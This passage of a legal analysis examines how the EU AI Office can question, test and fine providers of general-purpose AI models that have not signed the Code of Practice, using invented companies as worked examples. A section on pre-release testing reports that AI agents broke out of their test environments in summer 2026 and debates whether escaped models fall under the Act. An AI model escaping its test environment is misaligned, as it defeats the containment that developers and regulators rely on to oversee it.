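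Uuk criticised the draft from the other side, calling its independence rules weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But he acknowledged that few people are qualified to test advanced models, and suggested waiting until August 2028 before restricting experts because of past ties to industry. He also wanted to bar experts from taking jobs with providers for 12 months after an appointment, so that they would not write favourable reports in the hope of being hired. The final text contains no such ban.

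The same expert may test several competing models, which CCIA Europe considers a risk to trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators can unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. But if the same team tested both Larkfield's model and a signatory's, the Office could compare the results directly.

### From the draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft of the Regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The table compares the draft's main provisions on access and experts with those in the final version. The table quotes the draft from PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, and the comments quoted above.

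| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on access | No test linking access to the purpose of the evaluation | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Weights, source code, hosting infrastructure | Included | Included |
| Employee-level access | Included | Included, and expressly not the limit |
| System state | Inspect and modify | Inspect and modify |
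| Logging | "Disable and remove", to the extent necessary | "Disable", to the extent necessary |
| Speed of compliance | In a timely and effective manner | Without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision |
| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Providers' comments on experts | No provision | Reasoned observations |

Industry gained some procedural protection but lost on the main question, how deep access can go. The wording on employees is, if anything, broader than before. According to PPC Land, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had complained that this standard would vary between providers and wanted to replace it with access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". "Appropriate" is weaker than "necessary", but the difference may not matter much in court because the Commission's decisions must be proportionate anyway.

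The Commission did not adopt Uuk's proposal that it publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed. The Regulation has no rule on publishing the results. Unless the Commission announces its evaluations voluntarily, outsiders will struggle to find out whether it tests non-signatories' models more often.

### Models whose weights are public

Some providers that have not signed the Code, including DeepSeek and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, let anyone download their models' weights. The AI Office can copy such a model onto its own computers, remove its safeguards, retrain it and examine all its internal activations without asking the provider. The objections about theft and logging largely do not apply in these cases.

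It is less clear whether the Office must consult the AI Board first. Article 92 requires consultation before an evaluation, not just before a request for access, so the safer reading is that a formal evaluation requires consultation. But anyone can download the weights and test them, and it would be odd if only the Office had to consult 27 governments before running the same tests. The Office could probably test the model informally and then consult the Board before relying on the results against the provider.

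Retraining tests are essential for these models. Che and colleagues point out that prompts alone cannot measure the realistic risks of an open-weight model, because a malicious user can also alter the model itself. If Larkfield had published its weights, the score of 66% in the biology example would show what a user with modest skills could obtain, and the 28% would be almost irrelevant. Developers have not always run such tests. According to the same researchers, Meta did not report any before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3.

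The published weights do not answer every question, however, and there are several things the Office might still request under Article 92:

- earlier versions of the model, including the one before safety training, which would show what the provider changed;
- the source code for training and for any filters, if the provider has not published it;
- the provider's own chatbot or API, which may run with different instructions, tools and safeguards from the downloaded copy;
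- the software that turns the model into an agent, since Charnock and colleagues note that this can greatly affect performance even when the model is unchanged.

How much the Office needs to request depends on how open the provider is. It could do most of its work on a model as fully documented as Apertus without the provider's help. For a less open model, such as DeepSeek's, it would ask about the training data or the company's own safety tests through a request for information under Article 91. Non-signatories with open weights may therefore receive relatively few requests for access but many for documents.

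Access to hosting infrastructure causes the most difficulty. BSA observed that an open model may run in thousands of places across the Union, on servers that the provider neither owns nor controls. It asked the Commission to limit the rule to the provider's own infrastructure and create a separate procedure for approaching other hosts. The Commission did neither, and the Regulation still refers to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, while Article 92 allows the Commission to demand access only from the provider or its representative. A provider cannot open a server that belongs to someone else, so the sensible reading is that it must give access to what it controls. To see how a cloud company runs a downloaded copy, the Office would need another legal basis or the company's cooperation.

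## What the entire model lifecycle covers

Under paragraph 95 of the Guidelines, non-signatories may receive extra requests "throughout the entire model lifecycle". The phrase comes from the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles. It does not appear in Articles 91 and 92, which give the Commission its powers to request information and evaluate models. Recitals 114 and 115 call for providers of models with systemic risk to manage those risks, and to protect the model against attack, along its entire lifecycle. Neither recital defines the term, so the Commission defined it in section 2.2 of the Guidelines.

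### When a lifecycle starts and ends

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, in which the provider trains the model on a large amount of data to build its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before it do not count. The lifecycle includes all later development of the model by the provider or on its behalf, both before and after release. A fine-tuned version, a safety update and a version with better coding skills are therefore all the same model, even if the provider sells them under different names. This implies that the provider has a new model only when it starts a new large pre-training run.

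The Commission chose this broad definition because developers constantly derive versions from one another. They distil a large model into a smaller one, store its parameters at lower precision or merge the parameters of several models, and it is hard to say when the result becomes a different model. The definition spares providers from writing a new set of documentation for every version. But a provider's duties are ongoing, since each update can make the documentation out of date. Paragraph 95 mentions modifications as something the AI Office will need to know more about, so each time a non-signatory updates its model, the Office has a new reason to request information.

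The lifecycle matters most for models with systemic risk, because their providers must assess and mitigate the risks continuously. For other models, the documentation duty applies to "each model placed on the market", so the Office has little basis for objecting to missing documentation before release. The copyright policy must apply throughout the lifecycle, but developers usually collect most of their training text before the pre-training run begins. A literal reading of the definition would therefore exclude most of this collection, the stage that matters most to rightsholders. The Office can still ask about it, because Article 53 requires a policy for respecting reservations of rights and does not mention the lifecycle.

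The Guidelines do not say when a lifecycle ends. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has since said that the duties for an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission did not explain what counts as retirement.

### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies the model independently of the original provider becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is relative because retraining a large model takes more compute than retraining a small one on the same amount of data.

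Suppose a software firm, Brackwater, retrains Larkfield's model using 4 × 10^24 operations. Larkfield used 3 × 10^25, a third of which is 10^25, so Brackwater is well below the one-third threshold. But if Brackwater does not know Larkfield's figure and cannot estimate it, the Guidelines replace it with the threshold for systemic risk, 10^25. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24, which Brackwater exceeds. Brackwater therefore has good reason to ask Larkfield for the figure.

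If Brackwater becomes a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. Its duties on systemic risk are heavier. The Commission presumes the modified model also has systemic risk, so Brackwater must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The rationale is that Larkfield could not have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. Brackwater would also have to decide for itself whether to sign the Code.

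If a modification falls below the threshold, the modifier is not a provider, so the Office cannot send it a request under Article 91. The Office can ask Larkfield about the original model, but Larkfield may know nothing about Brackwater's modifications.

It can also be unclear who made a change. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API without giving them its weights. The Commission would decide these cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer's fine-tuning on Larkfield's servers could therefore count as Larkfield's own modification and become part of its model's lifecycle.

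### Does the Act apply before release?

Since the lifecycle starts with pre-training, paragraph 95 implies that the Office could send requests about a model months before anyone can buy it. The most disputed question about the lifecycle is whether the Act allows this, and the Commission's guidelines cannot settle it because they are not binding.

The case against covering the period before a model's first release is that a new model arguably has no provider yet to whom the Commission could address a request. Article 2 applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and the Act defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the same Article 2 wording after the July amendments. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and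 development activity that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a "general-purpose AI model", but the definition reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

A legislature can expressly regulate unreleased models, as California did in SB 53, which requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). The EU's AI Act has no such clause. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

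Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The duty to address development risks would be much less useful if a provider could ignore them until release, when development is largely over. Article 52 also requires a company to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. The Act therefore places at least one duty on companies with unreleased models.

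Opponents can reply that Article 55 describes which risks a provider must deal with, not when a company becomes one. The notification duty is similarly limited. The European Commission describes it as covering models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market", so under that description a company that builds a model purely for research has nothing to notify.

These positions conflict less than they appear to. The Office may have to wait until release to enforce Article 55, but it can then ask how the company managed risks during development, including where it tested the model and who could stop the tests. For a company that intends to sell its model, the positions therefore differ mainly on when it must answer these questions.

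Companies often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an evaluation organisation, that developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union.

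Pistillo bases another argument on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Under Article 3, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". If Larkfield gives its staff in the Union a coding agent built on an unreleased model, the model would legally be on the market. This argument covers most serious internal use, because a model can do little until the company connects it to tools and data.

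The same recital limits the argument, however, by exempting purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. An agent that helps Larkfield's engineers train its next model is harder to classify. Larkfield would call this internal research, while the Commission could answer that training models is essential to a company that sells them. Pistillo also accepts that research and testing before any internal deployment probably remain outside the Act.

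**Escape from a test.** The Commission made its newest argument after AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. An unnamed official told Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny.

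The best argument for this view is that the exclusion protects testing, and a model that attacks another company's servers is no longer just being tested. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes. The Act defines systemic risk partly by impact on the Union market, so it would be strange if a model that harmed companies across the Union fell outside the Act only because its developer had not yet started charging for it.

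The difficulty is that the wording may not cover a model that escapes. To place a model on the market, a company has to supply it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a developer whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. A developer could also argue that it never chose to test in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the EU's product liability rules let manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. He questioned whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should look at what the company did to prevent the escape.

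The Commission has two better arguments than the escape itself. First, if the model in the test was a new version of one already on sale, the lifecycle definition makes it the same model, and the exclusion for testing before a model reaches the market no longer clearly applies. Second, the Commission could treat an escape as evidence that the developer's risk assessment was inadequate. People familiar with the Commission's plans described the 2026 incidents to Bloomberg as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The second argument is strongest for a model that the developer has since released. For a new model that never leaves testing, the wording of the Act favours the developer.

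The Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies, according to Punto Informatico. A non-signatory would gain more than a signatory from winning the argument about Article 2. Signatories have committed in the Code to assess risks along the entire lifecycle and to continue *developing* a model only if they find its risks acceptable. That commitment would remain even if they won, whereas a non-signatory would have no equivalent duty before release.

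### Larkfield's model from training to withdrawal

The table shows what the Office could obtain at each stage for the new model in Larkfield's calendar above, assuming Larkfield has still not signed the Code. Larkfield notifies the model to the Commission on 3 May 2027 and releases it on 6 September. "Disputed" means the answer depends on the arguments about unreleased models.

| Stage | What the Office may ask informally | What it may compel | What a signatory would have reported |
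|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, from 10 May 2027 | Plans for training, testing and security | The notification and its supporting information; other requests disputed | The same notification; its framework, by 7 June |
| Internal testing, from 12 July | Early results, voluntary access | Disputed, unless Larkfield also uses the model to serve customers | Nothing more, unless its framework changes or a serious incident occurs |
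| Release, 6 September | Clarifications, notice of planned changes | Documentation, necessary further information and, on the grounds in Article 92, access | Its Model Report, or an interim report with the full one by 27 September |
| Major update, January 2028 | A preview of the new version | Updated documentation, information about the change and, on the same grounds, access | An updated Model Report |
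| Withdrawal, January 2030 | Plans for remaining copies and users | Documentation and information about past compliance; access if the model remains in use | Its earlier reports; it also keeps detailed records for ten years after release |

Larkfield must estimate the model's training compute before it starts pre-training. It reports 6.2 × 10^25 operations and explains how it reached that figure. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so the true number should lie between about 4.3 and 8.1 × 10^25. If Larkfield fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and may fine the company.

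The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" during training, and Larkfield can decline to take part. But the Office can still send a formal request about an older model that Larkfield already sells. If Larkfield uses the same copyright policy and risk committee for all its models, the Office will also learn a good deal from the answers about the one in training.

*Internal testing.* At this stage the Office has little reason to demand more from Larkfield than from a signatory, because it would not routinely have a signatory's test results yet either. But it would have the signatory's framework and know which results should delay a release. Larkfield could provide most of that missing information by sending a short description of its own criteria.

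Suppose that on 2 August, five weeks before release, Larkfield starts using the model to answer complaints from customers in the Union. It wants to save money and does not consider this a launch. On the Commission's reading, the model is now on the market because it is essential to a service for others. Larkfield needs complete documentation that day, and the Office can send a formal request. A signatory would face the same problem with its Model Report.

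*Release.* From 6 September the dispute no longer affects new requests, and the Office can also ask about the preceding months. Its first request to Larkfield will probably be long, because it will have to ask for much of the information that a signatory would have provided in its Model Report.

The European Commission can also stop a release or suspend sales. In urgent cases, the Implementing Regulation allows it to order a company not to make a model available, even before it opens proceedings. Such an order requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a finding that the company appears to have infringed the Act. That finding would be difficult to make before release if the company's only duty at that stage were notification.

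*Major update.* In January 2028 Larkfield retrains the model with another 2.5 × 10^25 operations, 40% of the original compute, so that it can work on software for hours without supervision. Because Larkfield did the retraining itself, the model remains the same one, and Larkfield has to update its documentation and reassess the risks. If Brackwater had done the retraining, it would have become the provider of the modified version.

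A signatory would have updated its Model Report before the new version went on sale. The Office might learn of Larkfield's update from a press release and would then have to ask what had changed. The reasoning of paragraph 95 is most convincing in this situation, and Larkfield can most easily avoid extra requests here by writing to the Office before it asks. The Office also has a stronger claim to information about tests of the new version than it had in July, because the model is already on the market.

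If Larkfield had instead trained a successor from scratch, the successor would be a new model, and Larkfield would have to make a new notification and would still face the same dispute about testing.

In January 2030 Larkfield stops selling the model but keeps using it to generate training data for its successors. The Commission's definition of the lifecycle includes use as well as availability, so the model is probably not retired. Larkfield could reply that this use is purely internal. Even if Larkfield deletes every copy, the Office may still need documents to establish whether it complied while the model was on sale. If Larkfield had published the weights, withdrawing the model would have little effect, because the company could not retrieve copies that others had downloaded.

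### Models from before August 2025

Article 111 gives all providers, whether or not they signed the code, until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so the broad definition here favours providers. A company that released a model in June 2025 and retrained it heavily in 2026 still has the same model and keeps the later deadline. A replacement from a new pre-training run would not get the later deadline, even under the same product name.

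The release date could determine how the Office may use its powers. If Larkfield had released its existing model in June 2025, the Office's January 2027 request for its copyright policy would have come almost seven months before the company had to have one, so the Office could not treat a missing policy as a breach. It could still ask what Larkfield was doing to prepare, since Article 111 requires providers to "take the necessary steps" by the deadline, though Larkfield could argue that this information was not yet necessary to assess compliance. The power to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks does not depend on a breach, so the later deadline probably does not rule out such an evaluation.

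Even after the deadline, the Commission will not require providers to retrain an older model or make it unlearn material if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and training summary. A non-signatory can expect questions about that justification, particularly if it claims that records of its training data no longer exist.

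The longer deadline does not apply to models still in training on 2 August 2025. Their providers had to comply when they released the model and, if it had systemic risk, notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August.

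## Refusal, fines and rights of defence

If Larkfield received a valid request about its data brokers and did not reply, the AI Office would probably try to talk to the company first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Office may use its formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient. But the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a formal request, even if the company has broken no other rule.

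### What the Commission can fine, and how much

Under Article 101, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

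The Commission could therefore fine Larkfield for refusing access even if the model later proved safe. Because negligence is enough, it could also fine the company for carelessly giving a false answer. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who will handle requests and who will check the answers for accuracy.

Fines on all four grounds are capped at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) wrongly gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that fail to answer requests or deny access. As a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows, the lower figures come from Article 99(5), which concerns misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

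| Provider's turnover | 3% of turnover | Cap under Article 101 | Cap if the lower figures applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 billion | €3 billion | €3 billion | €1 billion |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €7.5 million |

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is therefore €15 million for every provider with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, that is 7.5% of turnover. Article 101 has no lower cap for small companies, so they have to rely on the general rule that fines must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

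When the same cap applies to refusing a request and to the underlying breach, a provider gains little by hiding a serious breach. If the fine for refusal were capped at 1% of turnover, a company that expected a 3% fine for the breach would do better to refuse.

Ignoring a request from the Commission is riskier for a non-signatory than for a signatory. A signatory has at least promised to follow the Code and may have sent a Model Report. As a non-signatory, Larkfield has to demonstrate that its own measures are adequate, so if it does not answer, the Commission may conclude both that it ignored the request and that it failed to show compliance.

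The Commission has no clear way to increase the pressure on a company that keeps refusing. In the competition case about Meta's documents, it could threaten a penalty of €8 million a day. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty payments" but, unlike the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, sets no grounds, procedure or maximum for them. The final Implementing Regulation does not set them either. A company could therefore challenge any daily penalty by arguing that the Act does not properly provide for one.

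### How the Code can reduce a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission must take into account the commitments a provider has made in a code of practice when it sets a fine. In paragraph 96 of the Guidelines, the Commission says it "may" treat commitments "implemented in line with" an adequate code as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances.

The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under the code, but does not require it to lower the fine because of them. The Guidelines offer a reduction only for commitments that the company has carried out, and neither text specifies the size of the reduction. Under the Act's wording, a broken commitment could count against a signatory, although the Guidelines mention only mitigation. The commitments should also have some connection with the infringement. For example, a good copyright policy would probably not reduce the fine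 for a company that lied about its safety tests.

Larkfield has only a weak argument for obtaining the same reduction through equivalent measures. The specific rule in Article 101 does not help it, because it has made no commitments in a code. It could argue that paragraph 96 refers to commitments that a company has "implemented", and that a company can implement the Code's commitments without signing. But the paragraph appears in a section about the effects of adhering to a code, which the Commission seems to equate with signing.

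Larkfield has a better argument based on gravity and proportionality. Suppose that Larkfield and a signatory each pay for a thorough external evaluation, the signatory because it promised one in the Code and Larkfield on its own initiative, but both negligently overlook the same cybersecurity risk. They took the same care and caused the same harm, so Larkfield's infringement is no graver than the signatory's. Larkfield might well receive a similar reduction in its fine, but it would have to persuade the Commission that its evaluation was as good as the one the Code requires.

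### Measures and binding commitments

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Article 53 or with the duty to appoint a representative. It can require the provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also require the provider to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

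The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model does not depend on an evaluation, although its power to require mitigation measures does. A provider that refuses access to avoid mitigation measures could therefore still face a ban. If Larkfield refused access to a model that appeared dangerous, the Commission could argue that it had to stop sales because it could not assess the risk. The Commission would still have to show that a less drastic step, such as restricting one function, would not be enough.

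Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue in which the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate the risk. The Commission may make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

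This option does not depend on signing the Code. Larkfield could promise, for example, that someone other than the head of research would approve each release. That promise would then be legally binding, unlike a signatory's voluntary promise under the Code. If the Commission later fined Larkfield, Article 101 would also require it to take the commitment into account, giving Larkfield a stronger claim to a reduction than it has now. But Larkfield cannot insist on a dialogue, and a non-signatory without a systemic-risk model cannot use this procedure.

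### Interim measures

A full investigation may take too long if a model is causing harm. In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, under Article 5 of the Implementing Regulation, but only before it opens proceedings. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, since a serious risk may emerge partway through an investigation. He also asked for explicit confirmation that the power covers models already on sale, but the final text does not give it.

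*Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), by the trade association CCIA Europe, argues more fundamentally that the AI Act provides for interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add a power the Act lacks. The argument is serious because the Act authorises the Commission to regulate the procedure for evaluations and fines, and an order to keep a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a fine. The Commission could avoid the dispute by restricting the model under Article 93, which is part of the Act itself.

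CCIA Europe also complained that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before an interim order. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced online in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, partly addresses this by giving providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation. Authorities must give reasons for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for comments. In urgent cases they can act first, but they must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure.

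The same ten-day minimum appears to apply to ordinary measures under Article 93, because the Implementing Regulation's longer deadline covers only fines. Larkfield could therefore have less time to oppose a recall than to oppose a fine, even if the recall would cost it far more.

### From opening proceedings to a fine

The Commission can request information and test a model before it opens proceedings, so a company may have already answered several requests when proceedings begin. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January.

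If the Commission intends to impose a fine, it first sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing. The draft had allowed 14 days, while CCIA Europe wanted four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The response may not exceed 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes. CCIA Europe asked for exceptions to the page limit in complex cases, but the final text contains none and does not provide for an oral hearing.

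Larkfield can request access to the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. Only its outside advisers can read the unredacted file, so its own engineers, who know the model best, cannot help review it. If an outside expert finds an important document that Larkfield has not seen, the expert has one week to ask the Commission for a version that the company may read. Internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel remain closed, so Larkfield might never learn why the panel suspected its model.

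If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by decision. It can reopen them, for instance if the provider breaks its binding commitments, if its answers were misleading or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe wanted reopening to require significant new evidence. The Commission kept a non-exhaustive list of examples, so a company cannot treat a closed case as final.

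### How long the risk of a fine lasts

The Commission normally has five years from the day of an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start only when the infringement ends. Leaving a request unanswered is probably a continuing infringement, so a company could not avoid a fine by waiting five years.

Requests for access and the opening of proceedings restart the period, just as requests for information do. Suppose Larkfield gives one misleading answer in March 2027:

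- If the Commission does nothing, it can impose a fine until March 2032.
- If it sends a further request about the matter in February 2032, the period runs until February 2037.
- If it opens proceedings in June 2035, a new five-year period would end in 2040, but the ten-year maximum brings the deadline forward to March 2037.

The limitation period also stops running while a Commission decision is before the EU courts. If Larkfield challenged a decision in this case and the litigation took two years, the final deadline would move to March 2039.

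CCIA Europe proposed that each request should pause the five-year limitation period instead of restarting it. Uuk supported the Commission's approach because complex investigations take time and the same period applies in competition law and under the EU's digital laws. A request about an unrelated matter should not restart the period, since the request must concern the conduct the Commission wants to fine. Larkfield should record which issue each request concerned to prevent later arguments.

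### Review by the EU courts

A company can challenge a fine before the General Court within two months and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine themselves. If the Commission ignored measures that were as good as the Code's, Larkfield could ask the court to correct the amount directly.

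The courts can normally only annul or uphold other decisions, such as a demand for access or an order to withdraw a model. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a decision. If Larkfield believes that a demand for its model's weights is unlawful, it should ask the court for interim relief before the deadline. If it simply refuses and the court later sides with the Commission, it risks a fine for the refusal.

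### A non-signatory with no presence in the Union

Enforcement is hardest against a company such as Quillon, another invented provider. Quillon is based outside the Union and has not signed the Code. It sells access to a systemic-risk model over the internet to customers in several Member States, but it has no office, assets or representative there.

The Act still applies to Quillon. Article 2, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's online collection of AI laws, covers providers that place models on the Union market wherever they are established. Quillon is already in breach because it has not appointed a representative in the Union. The Commission can prove this breach without Quillon's help, fine the company for it, and use Article 93 to tell the company to appoint a representative.

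The first practical difficulty may be contacting Quillon. The AI Office can normally write to a provider's representative, but here it has to reach the company abroad. The Implementing Regulation provides for digital transmission but sets out no procedure for when a company ignores the AI Office's messages. To fine Quillon for not answering, the Commission would need evidence that the request had arrived. Otherwise, it could hardly call the silence intentional or negligent.

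Once the Commission has that evidence, Quillon cannot stop the case by staying silent. The Commission has to give the company a chance to respond, but if the deadline passes without a response, it can decide anyway. It can rely on public documents, complaints from European customers and what it learns by using the model as an ordinary customer.

Collecting the fine is harder. Under the EU treaties, national courts in the Member States enforce Commission fines, but courts elsewhere generally do not enforce foreign regulatory penalties. The Commission might be able to seize payments that European customers owe Quillon. It has five years to enforce a fine after the decision becomes final, and each enforcement attempt restarts that period, with no overall maximum. The Commission could therefore still collect the fine if Quillon opened a European office much later.

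The Commission could also order Quillon to leave the market, but Article 93 applies to model providers and gives the Commission no power to make a cloud company or an internet provider block the model. Customers might leave without an order, especially businesses that need documentation from Quillon to meet their own duties under the Act. A company that wants to keep large European customers therefore has much more reason to cooperate than one that sells mainly to individuals over the internet.

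A representative would make Quillon easier to supervise. Article 54 requires the representative to check that the provider has met its duties, keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and supply information on request (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A non-signatory's representative therefore needs to understand how the company complies without the Code, and may itself want to see a gap analysis. But the representative does not have to pay the provider's fines under Article 101, so appointing one does not solve the problem of collecting them.

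If Quillon instead offered an open-source model that had no systemic risk and qualified for the Act's exemptions, it could lawfully operate without a representative. The Office would then have to request Quillon's copyright policy from the company abroad, and would have few ways to compel an answer.

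## Whether the difference in treatment is justified

The Commission has the same powers over Quillon, Larkfield and every signatory, so it needs a reason to use them more often against companies that have not signed. It argues in paragraph 95 of the Guidelines that the AI Office knows less about how these companies comply. This justifies some extra questions, but fewer than the paragraph suggests, and it does little to justify extra demands for access to models.

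### The argument from missing information

The Commission does not set out its reasoning step by step, but the argument appears to be:

1. The AI Office must know how each provider complies with the Act.
2. Signatories disclose this by following the Code.
3. The Office therefore knows less about non-signatories.
4. The Office may ask a provider for information that it needs and lacks.
5. So the Office may ask non-signatories for more.

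The first premise follows from the Office's task as supervisor, but the Office does not need the same amount of information about every company. It needs far more detail about a model with systemic risk than about a small one, whether or not the provider has signed the code.

The second premise is about following the Code, which is different from signing it. To sign, a company sends the Office a form signed by a senior executive or someone else with authority to bind it. The European Commission says that providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere". The Office learns how a company tests its models and where its data comes from only later, when the company does what it promised. The law firm Kennedys points to the Model Report as the main disclosure, but only signatories with systemic-risk models have to send one. The premise is therefore true of the companies with the most capable models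 and largely false of the rest.

The third premise may be true on average but false for a particular company. Latham & Watkins told clients that non-signatories have to explain to the Office how their measures ensure compliance, and a company that does this thoroughly may leave the Office better informed than a small signatory does. The Commission seems to assume that such explanations will be less detailed than a signatory's reports, or at least harder to use. It is reasonable to expect them to be harder to use. Signatories' reports all cover the same commitments, so an official who has read one knows what to look for in the next. A company with its own system uses its own terms and divides up the work in its own way, and the official will have questions about these even if nothing is missing.

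The fourth premise is sound for document requests, within the limits set by the word "necessary". It is weaker for access to models, because the Office has as much reason to test a signatory's model as a non-signatory's.

It is therefore reasonable to predict that the Office will usually send more requests to non-signatories if it usually has less information about them. But this does not justify asking a particular company for more information simply because it did not sign the code.

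### What a complete gap analysis leaves open

If Larkfield sends a gap analysis that covers every measure in the Code, with evidence for each entry, the Office has the company's account of what it does. The Office does not know whether that account is accurate, but the same is true of a signatory's Model Report, so this is no reason to question Larkfield more than a signatory.

The Office also has to decide whether Larkfield's measures are good enough, a question already settled for the Code's own measures. Even if Larkfield described its single risk committee perfectly, the Office would have to judge whether the committee controls risk as well as four separate roles would. The Office might reasonably ask for the minutes of a meeting at which the committee delayed a release.

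This reason is better than the one the Commission gives in paragraph 95, because it still holds when a company has fully described its measures. But it applies only where a company departs from the Code, and only until the Office has reached a view on the measure.

### Two providers with identical filings

Two hypothetical companies, Aldmoor and Bexcombe, have equally capable systemic-risk models. Each has adopted every measure in the Code word for word. On the same day, each sends the Office the same framework and the same Model Report, with only the names changed. Aldmoor has signed the Code, but Bexcombe has not, because its board refuses on principle to sign voluntary agreements with regulators. The Office sends Aldmoor 10 questions and Bexcombe 30.

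Aldmoor's promise is the only difference left that could explain the 20 extra questions. The Office has the same documents from both companies, so missing information cannot explain them. Doubts about adequacy cannot explain them either, because the measures come from the Code.

The Office can infer something about Aldmoor's future conduct from that promise. Aldmoor has undertaken to keep its report up to date and to report incidents within fixed deadlines, while Bexcombe could drop a measure at any time without breaking a commitment. The promise gives only limited assurance, because a signatory can withdraw whenever it likes and breaking a commitment is not in itself a breach of the Act. Still, if Aldmoor withdrew, the Office would know that something had changed there, whereas it would get no such signal from Bexcombe.

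This justifies asking Bexcombe from time to time whether its measures have changed. Bexcombe could remove the need to ask by committing in writing to tell the Office about changes before it makes them. The Office would then find it hard to justify the other 19 questions.

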